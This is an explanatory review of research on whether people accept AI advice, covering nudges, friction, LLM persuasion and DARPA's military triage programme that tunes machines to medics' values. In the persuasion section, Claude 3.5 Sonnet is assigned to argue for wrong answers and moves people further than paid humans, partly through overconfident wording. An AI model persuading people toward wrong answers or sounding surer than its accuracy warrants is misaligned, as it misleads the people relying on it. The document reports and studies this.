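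Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people tire of weighing every recommendation against their own view. The experts who got a break reported less mental burden, but the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point gap unexplained. The group with constant advice also received some pointless recommendations, because on two problems the AI suggested a different good option to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline.

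All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm, and the experts' final answers did seem to improve. If some of the advice had been wrong, the same readiness to accept it could have led them to make errors. The researchers told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, but they picked the problems on which it gave no advice at random. Its silences therefore contained no information about the quality of the advice, yet they still made experts more receptive to it. A supplier could get the same effect from a machine that occasionally withheld advice at random. Abstention improves people's decisions only if the machine withholds advice where it would have been wrong, or where they would have done better alone.

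### Graphs that people can inspect

A machine can show both its answer and what it has extracted from its input. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people seven questions each about the order of events in videos of everyday activities. The participants were at a technical university, most of them in computer science and engineering. After giving their own answer, they saw an answer that they believed came from an AI, and 28 of them also saw an editable graph of the objects and actions in the video. Participants then rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate the task fully.

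People who saw the graphs were willing to delegate more. But the groups were small and uneven, and the estimated odds ratio of 81 has a margin of error from 21 to 313, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The graphs may also have worked partly because people could change them. Of the 28 people, 16 edited or deleted at least one part, and people are more willing to use a machine they can adjust.

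The graphs did not make people's delegation match their trust more closely. Chiatti and colleagues counted a mismatch when someone with high trust (3 or 4) did not delegate fully, or when someone with lower trust did. Of the high-trust responses, 79% were mismatches, mostly because people wanted to check the AI's work. Checking a machine that one trusts is often sensible, so such a mismatch needn't be a mistake. Chiatti and colleagues leave open whether the graphs help people notice wrong answers, which a hospital would need to know before paying for them.

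### Defaults, social norms and human-like design

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody changes it. If the triage form opens with the machine's level already filled in, accepting it takes the least effort. The level may also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment on maths scores did change most of the pre-filled estimates, but usually by too little to correct the worst ones, as one would expect from an anchor. No group started with an empty box and then saw the same estimates, so we can't tell how much of this came from the default.

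A default is as easy to accept when it is wrong as when it is right. A hospital could make its defaults more likely to be right by filling in the level only for kinds of patient on which the machine has a good record, and leaving the box empty for everyone else.

Social norms are what people in a group usually do or approve of. A supervisor might use them by telling new nurses that most of their colleagues follow the machine's advice. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites an earlier study in which seeing other people use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

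Their own experiment examined regret as a possible reason. The 245 participants imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. In some versions of the story, colleagues or a superior usually ask an AI tool for advice, and in others they usually ask a senior analyst. The employee consults one or the other, and the client then complains about the report. Participants rated the employee's regret on a five-point scale.

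Regret was higher after using the AI than after asking the analyst. The gap was 1.14 points when the norm was to ask the analyst, but only about 0.62 points when the norm was to use the AI. Whether the norm came from colleagues or a superior made no significant difference. The participants didn't choose whether to use the AI, and every version of the story ended badly, so the experiment measured how people expect to feel after a failure, not whether they would accept advice.

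Still, the result suggests how a norm could raise acceptance. An employee who did what everyone else does has less to regret if the decision goes wrong, whether the machine is good or bad. If each nurse follows the machine because the others do, a high acceptance rate is no evidence that any of them has checked it.

Designers can also make a machine seem human by giving it a name, a voice or a friendly manner. In the sales-call experiment in Chugunova and Sele's review, purchases collapsed when customers learned at the start that the caller was a chatbot, which shows how much acceptance can depend on who people think they are dealing with. The experiment doesn't show how a human-like manner affects people who know they are talking to a machine, and buying a financial product differs from following medical advice. A pleasant voice also doesn't help a nurse tell a right level from a wrong one.

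### A machine that argues for its answer

A language model can respond to a person's doubts, which a fixed explanation cannot do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this moves people towards right and wrong answers. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for right answers. Most of them had a chat partner who tried to talk them into one of the options. The partner was either the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who was paid for succeeding. The partner had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

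| Chat partner | Quiz takers' accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Conversation therefore moved people towards whichever answer their partner defended, and Claude moved them further than human partners did, whether the answer was right or wrong.

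In practice a machine would argue for its own answer, not one that chance had assigned to it. If it is right on a share *q* of questions, and people respond as they did in the quiz, their accuracy will be

82.4q + 55.1(1 − q)

If *q* is above about 0.55, this is higher than the 70.2% that people score alone. A model that was right 90% of the time would bring them to about 80%, which is better than they do alone but worse than if they had copied its answers. This estimate is rough, because the quiz takers had reason to be wary and their partner misled them about half the time. People who knew that a machine was usually right would probably accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

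The quiz takers did become more resistant to bad arguments. With each question, the share who went along with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share who accepted its right answers did not fall significantly. After staying at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop with human partners. People were not randomly assigned to have this experience, so other differences between them may be involved, but the pattern resembles the 2015 experiments, in which errors damaged confidence in a model more than confidence in a person.

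Claude may have succeeded partly because it sounded certain. It wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with the humans' 14, and made more use of words such as "completely" and "totally". When Liu and colleagues analysed five features of the chats together, only these words helped to explain Claude's advantage. They can't be the whole explanation, because a second model, DeepSeek v3, used them even more and was less persuasive. Still, a company that trains its model to write with more conviction may be making its answers seem more confident to users without making them more accurate.

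The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* is closer to ordinary use, because people could question the model as they wished and it had no assigned side. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 (a model from 2023) and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on three of each person's four, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

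Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, short of the 75% they would have got by copying the model's answers. They moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but further when it was right. A person who started out undecided and moved by the average amount would have ended up 82% sure of the model's answer when it was right, and 69% sure when it was wrong.

In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, the participant still ended with the right one. In 20 of these, the model had given the right answer this time. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what they learned by questioning it in different ways. Skilful questioning can therefore expose an error, but most people who faced one didn't manage to do this.

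Half the participants first read an argument for each of the two answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant benefit. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate. Reading both arguments is likely to help most when the machine is often wrong, because there are more errors to protect people from.

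In a second experiment in the same paper, participants who read long answers by GPT-4 and then looked for evidence online came away more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Today's models are far more capable than those in either paper, so people who go along with them will be right more often. But when these models are wrong, their arguments are probably harder to fault.

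### Making acceptance slower

Some designers deliberately make it harder to accept a machine's answer. This approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think first, for example by having them wait, give their own answer or ask to see the machine's. Features of this kind reduced overreliance in the 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. But answering first does not guarantee good judgement afterwards. Participants in *Confirmation bias* always answered before they talked to the model, and they still adopted many of its errors.

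A related method is friction, any feature that makes a step take more time or effort. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, maths, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer. Beforehand, they took a quiz with five questions on each topic. In the friction group, anyone who had beaten the model's expected score on a topic had to click a second button to see its answers on that topic. Beside the second button was an estimate of how many questions out of ten the participant and the model would each get right.

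The friction group asked for the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They asked less often even in biology, where nobody had scored high enough on the quiz to get the second button. People who were reminded that the model was weaker than they were at maths may have come to doubt it in biology too, where, judging by the quiz, it was at least as good as any of them. An intervention meant to prevent overreliance on the model in one topic can therefore cause underreliance in another.

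Collins and colleagues didn't record people's answers before showing them the model's, so they can't tell whether people needed the help they skipped. They also can't separate the effect of the extra click from that of the reminder. The reminder is unreliable because it is based on only five questions. Someone who can answer 60% of the questions on a topic will get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. If the model is right 70% of the time, this person will in those cases read that they are better than the model when they are worse.

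Requiring extra effort can make people accept a machine's suggestions more often or less often. A form that makes nurses type a reason for each override would probably raise acceptance, and one that makes them type a reason for each acceptance would lower it. Either form would have its effect whether the suggested level was good or bad. To improve decisions, a hospital first has to know where the machine is likely to be wrong and then require the extra effort there.

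### Choosing between fast and slow

Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023), in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, propose a system that would decide case by case whether to hurry people along or slow them down. They call it FASCAI, for Fast and Slow Collaborative AI. It relies on nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open, and on the same distinction between fast and slow thinking that Van Rooy uses. It has three kinds of nudge:

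- A **fast nudge** shows the machine's recommendation immediately, before the person has had time to form a view. The recommendation serves as an anchor, and the person will probably accept it.
- A **slow nudge** lets the person decide first and then shows the recommendation. If the two differ, the person has to compare them.
- A **metacognitive nudge** lets the person decide first and then asks whether they want to see the recommendation, while stating the machine's confidence and track record. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and here the person has to consider how sure they are.

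With a fast nudge, an online shop would put a product in the customer's basket. With a slow nudge, it would wait for the customer to choose a product and then propose a different one. With a metacognitive nudge, it would ask whether the customer wanted to see alternatives.

A controller chooses the nudge, or leaves the decision entirely to the person or the machine. Its choice depends on the machine's confidence and on whether the person or the machine has done better on similar problems.

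| Machine's confidence | Machine has the better record | Person has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow nudge | Person decides alone |
| Medium | Fast nudge | Metacognitive nudge |
| High | Machine decides alone | Slow nudge |

Ganapini and colleagues are inconsistent about the fast nudge. In their table they reserve it for medium-confidence answers, as above, but in their text they assign it to high-confidence answers. Discouraging people from thinking does little harm when the machine is almost certainly right. At medium confidence, more of its answers will be wrong, and a fast nudge makes people less likely to notice. In those cases, a slow nudge would be better for a triage nurse who can see the patient, if there is time for one.

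Fast nudges also prevent the controller from measuring how well people do without the machine, because people see the recommendation before they have formed a view. The controller needs that measurement to fill in the columns of the table. If nurses improved or the machine got worse, the controller would keep using fast nudges based on an old comparison. Slow and metacognitive nudges avoid this problem because people give an independent first answer every time.

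Ganapini and colleagues had not yet tested FASCAI when they proposed it. Their open questions include whether a machine's recommendation creates a strong anchor at all, and whether decisions made this way would be better than those of the person or the machine alone. The table also reflects the values they chose: good decisions, human learning and human control. An organisation that cared more about speed would fill it in differently. Whatever the values, the controller depends on the machine's confidence being calibrated. If the machine had a better record overall but was confidently wrong about one group of patients, the controller would let it decide alone on the patients who most needed a nurse's attention.

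## Making the machine decide as its users would: the DARPA triage programme

A nurse who disagrees with a triage level may still reject it, however well a screen presents it. The US defence research agency DARPA has tried changing the decisions themselves, so that a machine decides as the person delegating to it would. In its In the Moment programme (ITM), cognitive scientists and software engineers work together on military triage. The programme is one of the clearest tests of whether people will delegate to a machine because its decisions resemble theirs.

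### Decisions with no agreed right answer

People often judge a machine by its error rate, which they can only calculate if they know the right answers. DARPA's call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), was about difficult decisions, which it defined as those where trusted experts often disagree, no answer is right, and the person deciding faces uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values. Suppose two casualties need a transfusion and a medic has only enough blood for one. One casualty is more badly hurt, and the other is more likely to survive. Two experienced medics might choose differently without either making a mistake. If a machine made the choice, nobody could say whether relying on it had been appropriate.

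DARPA proposed resemblance as a different basis for trust. Medics might trust a machine that showed the same attributes, such as tolerance of risk, as people they already trusted. DARPA used "trust" to mean being willing to let a machine make difficult decisions without human supervision. In one of the call's two examples, a small unit with little medical training could use a machine modelled on a group of expert medics. In the other, engineers could tune a field hospital's machine to decide as the senior surgeon would, since the surgeon would probably have to answer for its decisions. DARPA contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose makers fix the car's attitude to risk in advance. Military priorities can change from one mission to the next, so DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to them.

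DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names the teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology (SoarTech) would measure the attributes of human decision-makers, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build machines to match them. CACI would run the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses would advise on law, ethics and policy. To keep any company from evaluating its own work, the rules of the call did not allow the evaluator to also measure the attributes or build the machines.

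The engineers couldn't tune a machine to a medic until the cognitive scientists had expressed the medic's priorities as numbers. In *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, Molineaux, Weber and colleagues thank scientists at BBN and SoarTech for the datasets and for the functions that detect a decision-maker's profile. The cognitive scientists, in turn, needed the engineers to build machines with different priorities so they could test whether their numbers predicted trust.

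### Measuring the medic and tuning the machine

ITM's researchers measure attributes by giving medics short scenarios that force a choice. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the main evaluation and lists four attributes.

| Attribute | What a medic with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Put patients who are not to blame for the situation first |
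| Affiliation focus | Put patients from their own military unit first |
| Personal safety | Protect themselves first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

A scenario has to rule out other reasons for a choice, because a medic might treat a comrade first only because the comrade is bleeding more heavily. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory (Dstl), therefore describes affiliation focus as a preference between patients with comparable injuries.

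*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the machine. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and aversion to risk, and labelled the choices as high or low in the relevant attribute. The engineers gave a language model a definition of the attribute and told it to decide as someone high or low in that attribute would. Because the model's answers varied, they asked five times with the "high" instruction and five times with the "low" one. To get a high-fairness decision, they added a vote for an option each time the model chose it under the "high" instruction and subtracted one each time the model chose it under the "low" instruction. An option chosen four times under "high" and once under "low" would get 4 − 1 = 3 votes.

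Before tuning, the best of their models, a version of Llama 2, picked the high option 49.4% of the time and the low option 50.6%. After tuning, it picked the high option 83.0% of the time when the target was high, and the low option 86.4% of the time when the target was low. These figures are averages across attributes, some of which had few scenarios; fairness had only six. The method could steer the model towards either option. Low fairness in this dataset includes favouring one's own group, and the engineers could request it in the same way as high fairness.

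Kitware later used a formula instead of the language model to make the choice. In the system described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the formula picks the option closest to the target profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper on this method, represents targets as numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on affiliation focus and 0.6 on merit focus (all the numbers in this example are invented). The machine must choose between a soldier from the medic's unit who caused an accident, rated 0.9 for affiliation and 0.1 for merit, and an injured bystander, rated 0.1 and 0.9. Measured as a straight line, the distances from the medic's profile are

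soldier: √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51

bystander: √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.76

The machine treats the soldier first. If the medic had scored 0.4 on affiliation focus, the distances would have been 0.71 and 0.42, and the machine would have treated the bystander first. Anyone reviewing the decision can see which priority determined it, but they must trust the language model's ratings.

The researchers also need an alignment score, which expresses how closely a machine's decisions match a person's. A medic who tends to save the greatest number of lives won't do so every time, so Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe each person's answers as a probability distribution. This team, from SoarTech and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, compares the person's distribution P with the machine's distribution Q by their Jensen-Shannon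 divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. With entropy measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If a medic favours their own unit in 80% of two-way choices, the divergence is about 0.01 if the machine does so in 70% and about 0.28 if it does so in 20%.

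A machine can match a medic perfectly on this measure and still make different decisions. If each favours the medic's unit in 80% of cases, they might do so in different cases, and could agree in as few as 60%. The score describes a style of deciding, so a medic who delegates because of it could still be surprised by the machine's choice for a particular patient.

### Early tests

In SoarTech's first structured test, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either of the two attributes studied. One was a preference for saving the most lives, and the other was a preference for patients likely to regain a good quality of life. The 32 participants, who included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, rated decision-makers on both. Cohn and colleagues thought that the test had too few questions, about 12 per attribute, and that its scenarios were unclear.

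The researchers added injury-severity scores to the scenarios and ran another study. This time alignment predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after they rescored the same data with a method that compares each person's answers with those of a larger reference group. The new method may well be better, but trying a second analysis after a disappointing first one raises the chance of finding a link by luck, so the result needs testing on new participants.

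*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler test with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants made a triage choice, then rated their trust in a decision-maker who had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation between agreement and trust was weak, at 0.15 among people recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among those recruited on Amazon's MTurk. Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations build trust mainly among people who already agree with the decision, but their test of this was far from statistically significant.

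### What the military medics chose

For the main evaluation, McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. Each participant first answered scenarios that measured their attributes. The researchers then selected the machine profiles closest to and furthest from that person's own. Participants saw the decisions of an aligned machine, a misaligned one and an untuned baseline machine, rated how much they trusted each decision-maker, and had to say which they would delegate to.

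Trust rose with alignment (r = .22 when the researchers tuned machines on one attribute and .23 when they tuned them on several). When participants had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

A correlation of .22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (.22² = .048). If alignment and trust both followed bell curves, then of two ratings picked at random, the one for the better-aligned machine would be higher only about 57% of the time. The correlation might have been even weaker if the researchers had not included machines chosen to be as unlike the medic as possible.

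The 85% is much higher than the 57% probably because the two figures measure different things. Some medics rate every machine high and others rate every machine low, which weakens the correlation but doesn't affect one medic's choice between two machines. The aligned machine was also the best match available, so the gap in alignment between the two was often large. And a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. A medic who barely trusts either machine still has to pick one, so the 85% doesn't mean medics would hand over 85% of their decisions.

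The evaluation also reports that each one-unit rise in alignment, on the researchers' scale, multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned machine by 2.75 (the odds ratio). A one-unit rise would move a medic from a 50% chance of preferring the aligned machine to about 73%. The 85% is a separate figure, equivalent to odds of 5.7 to 1.

DARPA had set preliminary targets for both measures. It wanted people to prefer the aligned machine to the baseline 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second (the call gives 80% in one place). The evaluation met the 85% target. The targets for the correlation between alignment and trust were 0.3 and then 0.5. The correlation of 0.22 appears to miss both, though the targets refer to a slightly different statistic. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the preference targets as the share of human decisions delegated to AI,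 which makes them sound far more ambitious than they were.

A forced choice can't show how many medics would rather have kept the decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let people decline in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Their 121 participants received advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another gave reasons based on the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision. The third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

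When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision (40% of choices). When they considered the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched on both. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when deciding whom to consult, and 38% of the time when deciding whom to let act on their behalf. This suggests that people can prefer an aligned machine to others and still not want it to decide for them. The tasks were hypothetical and unlike battlefield decisions, so the 38% is not an estimate for medics.

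Hiding whether the decision-maker was a person or a machine may also have helped. DARPA planned to keep this from participants, and SoarTech's experiments did so. So did a British trial of the method in October 2025, according to Dstl, whose announcement gave no results. The medics in that trial learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had been assessing was an AI. Hiding the source is a sound way to isolate the effect of resemblance, but it also prevents participants' objections to machines making moral decisions from affecting their judgments. A medic in the field would know the decision-maker was a machine, and might refuse to delegate to it even after approving of its decisions in the experiment.

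### From triage to cyber defence

DARPA originally planned for the second phase to cover triage after mass casualty events. According to Kitware, the phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence, where a machine has to balance confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping systems running). If a hospital's network showed signs of an intrusion, shutting down the records system would protect patients' data but leave doctors without it for hours. Two competent security analysts could disagree about whether to shut it down.

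Priorities like these often conflict and can't always be tested one at a time, so Kitware has added a step that predicts which attributes matter for a given decision. Kitware is testing agents in simulated networks, but its account includes no figures on whether security analysts delegate more readily to an aligned agent. McVay and colleagues list cyber defence only as a possible direction for future research. DARPA's web page for the programme, *In the Moment*, now describes the aim as aligning "super intelligence" to individual humans, although the triage results came from language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek.

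The case for copying one person's priorities is weaker in cyber defence than in triage. A hospital, for example, owns its records system and can decide in advance how long an outage it will tolerate. If an analyst disagrees with that limit and delegates to a machine because it shares their own, they have overruled their employer.

### The medic who favours their own unit

A medic who scores high on affiliation focus might be given a machine tuned to match. The medic reviews its past decisions, finds them sensible and lets it run triage after the next attack. When injuries are comparable, the machine puts soldiers from the medic's unit ahead of civilians and soldiers from other units. The medic trusts the machine, but the patients who have to wait may wonder whether it deserves that trust.

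Tuning the machine to its users can be defended on ITM's premise that experts disagree and no answer is right. If so, values can legitimately differ, and there is no neutral machine to use instead. Even an untuned machine has tendencies. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, untuned Falcon picked the high-attribute option 60.6% of the time. When two patients are equally hurt, one has to wait whatever the machine's values are. The army already trusts the medic to make these decisions, and the machine would only continue a practice the army accepts.

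The objection is that the patients didn't choose those values. The medic's machine applies the medic's preferences to other people's lives, unlike a cautious machine that someone picks to manage their own savings. Disagreement among experts also doesn't make every expert's view acceptable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. Medics can still differ on how to weigh a severe injury against a poor chance of survival, but they have very little room to favour their own unit. Cohn and colleagues see a similar danger in machines that give great weight to quality of life, since these could put patients with severe disabilities last. They argue that personalised machines should stay within medical doctrine.

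The objection doesn't apply equally to all four attributes. Medics have some claim to decide how much danger they face, even if their caution harms their patients. Whether to search for casualties or stay with those already found is partly a question of fact. If records of past attacks showed which course saved more lives in given conditions, a machine should follow the records even where the medic would not. Merit focus and affiliation focus involve ranking patients for reasons other than medical need, and a medic's personal preference has the least authority there.

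Delegation can also make a medic's partiality more harmful. A medic who favours comrades may relent on seeing a particular stranger, while a machine can apply the same preference to every patient in a mass casualty event. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites research showing that people don't always judge humans and AI systems alike, so the public might excuse the preference in an exhausted medic but not in software. The medic is also less likely to notice the problem, because they have less reason to disagree with a machine tuned to share their priorities.

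Shared values don't make a machine competent, either. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate has to weigh an AI's values together with its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. A machine could have exactly the medic's priorities and still mistake a dying patient for a stable one. ITM's design largely avoided this problem, because its machines received descriptions of the casualties in a form software could read and didn't have to find a pulse or notice that someone had stopped breathing.

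A machine's resemblance to its user is therefore a reasonable ground for trust only after someone has checked the machine's medical competence and ruled out values that patients could fairly reject. Within those limits, a machine might follow the medic's view on when to search for more casualties, and choose at random between equally injured patients from different units. ITM's results suggest that a medic with a strong affiliation focus would trust that machine less than a machine that put the medic's comrades first.

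## Modelling the user: how the two sciences combine

DARPA's programme matched the machine's priorities to the medic's. An organisation can also leave the machine as it is and build a separate model of the people who receive its output. A hospital would have one model that predicts what will happen to a patient and another that predicts what the nurse will do on seeing the recommended level. Designers can use the second model to choose what the screen shows and sometimes what the machine recommends.

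Deloitte's *The last-mile problem*, an essay by James Guszcza, explains why anyone would combine the two sciences. A predictive model can identify the person or case that needs attention, but it can't show how to change anyone's behaviour. The essay calls this gap the last-mile problem and proposes closing it with behavioural science. The gap is wide in medicine. Meyer cites a review of clinical studies in which practitioners used decision support in an average of only 34.2% of the cases where they could have.

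Researchers call the combined field behavioural data science. The Living Library describes a handbook of the field, edited by Ganna Pogrebna and Thomas Hills. The handbook's four parts cover human behaviour, algorithmic behaviour, systems and culture, and applications.

### The design loop

Behavioural scientists and data scientists can divide the work into five steps.

| Step | Who leads | At the triage desk |
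|---|---|---|
| Propose why people reject the output | Behavioural scientists | Nurses may override the machine because they doubt that it knows what they can see |
| Measure whether that is the reason | Behavioural scientists | Nurses enter a level before seeing the machine's, some with a list of what the machine knows and some without |
| Predict who will accept what | Data scientists | A model estimates each nurse's chance of accepting a given level on a given screen |
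| Adapt the system | Both | The screen lists the missing information when that is likely to help |
| Test the result in the field | Both, with an independent evaluator | Randomly chosen nurses get the new screen, and the hospital compares what happens to patients |

If the trial fails, the team looks for another reason and starts again. DARPA divided its triage programme along similar lines.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a case from the online retailer Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box for each order. Sun and colleagues found that packers sometimes used a smaller box because the algorithm did not know that certain items fold or compress. Packers also switched to larger boxes, perhaps to save effort. The researchers predicted which orders had more than a 50% chance of an override and changed the recommended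 box for those. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The time saved is better evidence that the change helped than the fall in overrides, because an algorithm could also reduce overrides by recommending wastefully large boxes.

For the first step, the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) groups the reasons for resisting AI under motivation, capability and trust. A nurse may see no reason to change a habit, may find the system too much effort, or may feel that it threatens their competence. The report also describes an experiment in which people preferred human help when they could earn money for right answers, even though the AI was more accurate. When they started with the money and lost some for each mistake, the preference disappeared. A hospital could apply this by presenting its machine as a safeguard against missed emergencies. But the AI in the experiment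 deserved to be accepted, and the same framing might well persuade people to use a bad one.

The prediction step is easy to get wrong because the people most likely to accept the machine may not be the ones a change would affect. Deloitte's essay illustrates this with Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign. The campaign's data scientists ranked voters by how likely a visit was to persuade them, since visiting people who already supported Obama would have wasted the volunteers' time. Drawing on behavioural research, volunteers asked the people they visited to sign a card committing them to vote and to say what time of day they would go. A hospital likewise has reason to focus on the nurses whose decisions a new screen would change.

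Hrnjic and Tomczak (2019), in *Machine learning and behavioral economics for personalized choice architecture*, turn this into a rule. For each person, a model estimates the chance that each available nudge will work, and the system picks

the nudge *u* with the highest P(success | the person's traits, *u*)

One option is to leave the screen unchanged. Suppose the model predicts that an experienced nurse has a 50% chance of success with the plain screen, 65% with an explanation and 45% with a pre-filled level. For a new nurse, it predicts 80%, 78% and 81%. The experienced nurse gets the explanation. The new nurse's figures are so close that the hospital might as well keep the plain screen, particularly if changing it takes money or effort.

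Hrnjic and Tomczak consider randomised trial data ideal for training such a model. If the hospital had shown explanations only to nurses who asked for them, the model's estimate of the effect of reading an explanation could include the effect of being curious. Hrnjic and Tomczak also want the personalised system to do at least as well as giving everyone the single best nudge, since a poor model can assign the wrong nudge to many people. A trial that compares personalisation only with the old screen would not show whether the system meets that standard.

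### What each profession misses alone

Data scientists working alone can predict behaviour without knowing what causes it. Suppose a model predicts that nurses will override the machine most between two and four in the morning. The nurses may be tired, the patients may be sicker, or there may be no doctor around to ask. The model would predict equally well whichever explanation was true, but each calls for a different change.

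*Decoding human behavior with big data* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) gives a costly example. eBay spent up to $20 million a year on search advertisements and estimated that they brought in about $240 million in profit, but the estimate did not show how many of those customers would have bought something anyway. In large field experiments, advertisements tied to the company's brand name had no measurable short-term benefit. Advertising did influence new and infrequent customers, but the money spent on frequent customers made the average return negative.

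Analysts' choices can also change the answer. Meyer recounts a study in which 29 research groups used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. About two-thirds found a significant effect. Two competent teams could likewise disagree about which nurses respond to explanations. Meyer adds that analysts who have put a lot of effort into a system usually want it to succeed, and may keep analysing until the results match their expectations.

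Behavioural scientists working alone tend to learn what works on average. A nudge that raises acceptance by 10 percentage points could raise it by 10 for everyone, or by 40 for a quarter of the staff and not at all for the rest. A hospital can't tell from the average which nurses to use the nudge on. An experiment on nurses also can't show when acceptance is worth encouraging. The Behavioural Insights Team advises leaders to define appropriate adoption to avoid overreliance, but anyone writing that definition for a triage machine needs the data scientists' records of which patients the machine gets wrong.

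According to Meyer, no general model can yet predict people's attitudes to decision support. Such a model would have to account for the task, the quality of the machine, how well people do without it, time pressure, the social setting and differences between individuals. Researchers can't test every combination of these factors, so they need models that can predict attitudes for untested combinations.

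### Predicting who will accept what

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, built a model of this kind for single decisions. In the model, people weigh the facts of a case, and the AI's help changes the weights. The 202 participants, recruited online, each used six facts, such as age, body mass index and blood glucose, to judge whether each of 30 patients had diabetes. One group had no help. The others had an AI that was right 87% of the time. Depending on the group, it gave its recommendation and confidence straight away, gave its recommendation after the person had answered, or gave no recommendation and only highlighted the two facts that had influenced it most.

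The researchers first estimated how people decide without help. In their model, a person calculates a score by multiplying each fact by a weight and adding up the results, and a standard curve, the sigmoid, turns the score into a probability:

P(diabetes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A person answers "diabetes" if the probability is above 50%, which means a score above zero. When the AI recommends an answer at once, the score becomes

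score with help = own score ± (AI's confidence × shift)

The sign is plus if the AI's answer is "diabetes" and minus if it isn't. The shift measures how far the AI moves this person on this case and is negative for people who tend to go against the AI.

In an invented example, a person's own score is −0.4, which gives a probability of 40%, and their shift is 0.6. If the AI says "diabetes" with 90% confidence, the score rises to −0.4 + 0.54 = 0.14, the probability rises to 53%, and the person switches. With 60% confidence, the score rises only to −0.04 and the person keeps their answer. Once data scientists know a person's shift, they can predict which recommendations that person will accept.

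Li and colleagues fitted the model to half of each person's decisions and predicted the other half.

| Form of help | Decisions the model predicted correctly | Best result from the other models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and confidence at once | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Recommendation after the person's own answer | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Highlighted facts only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

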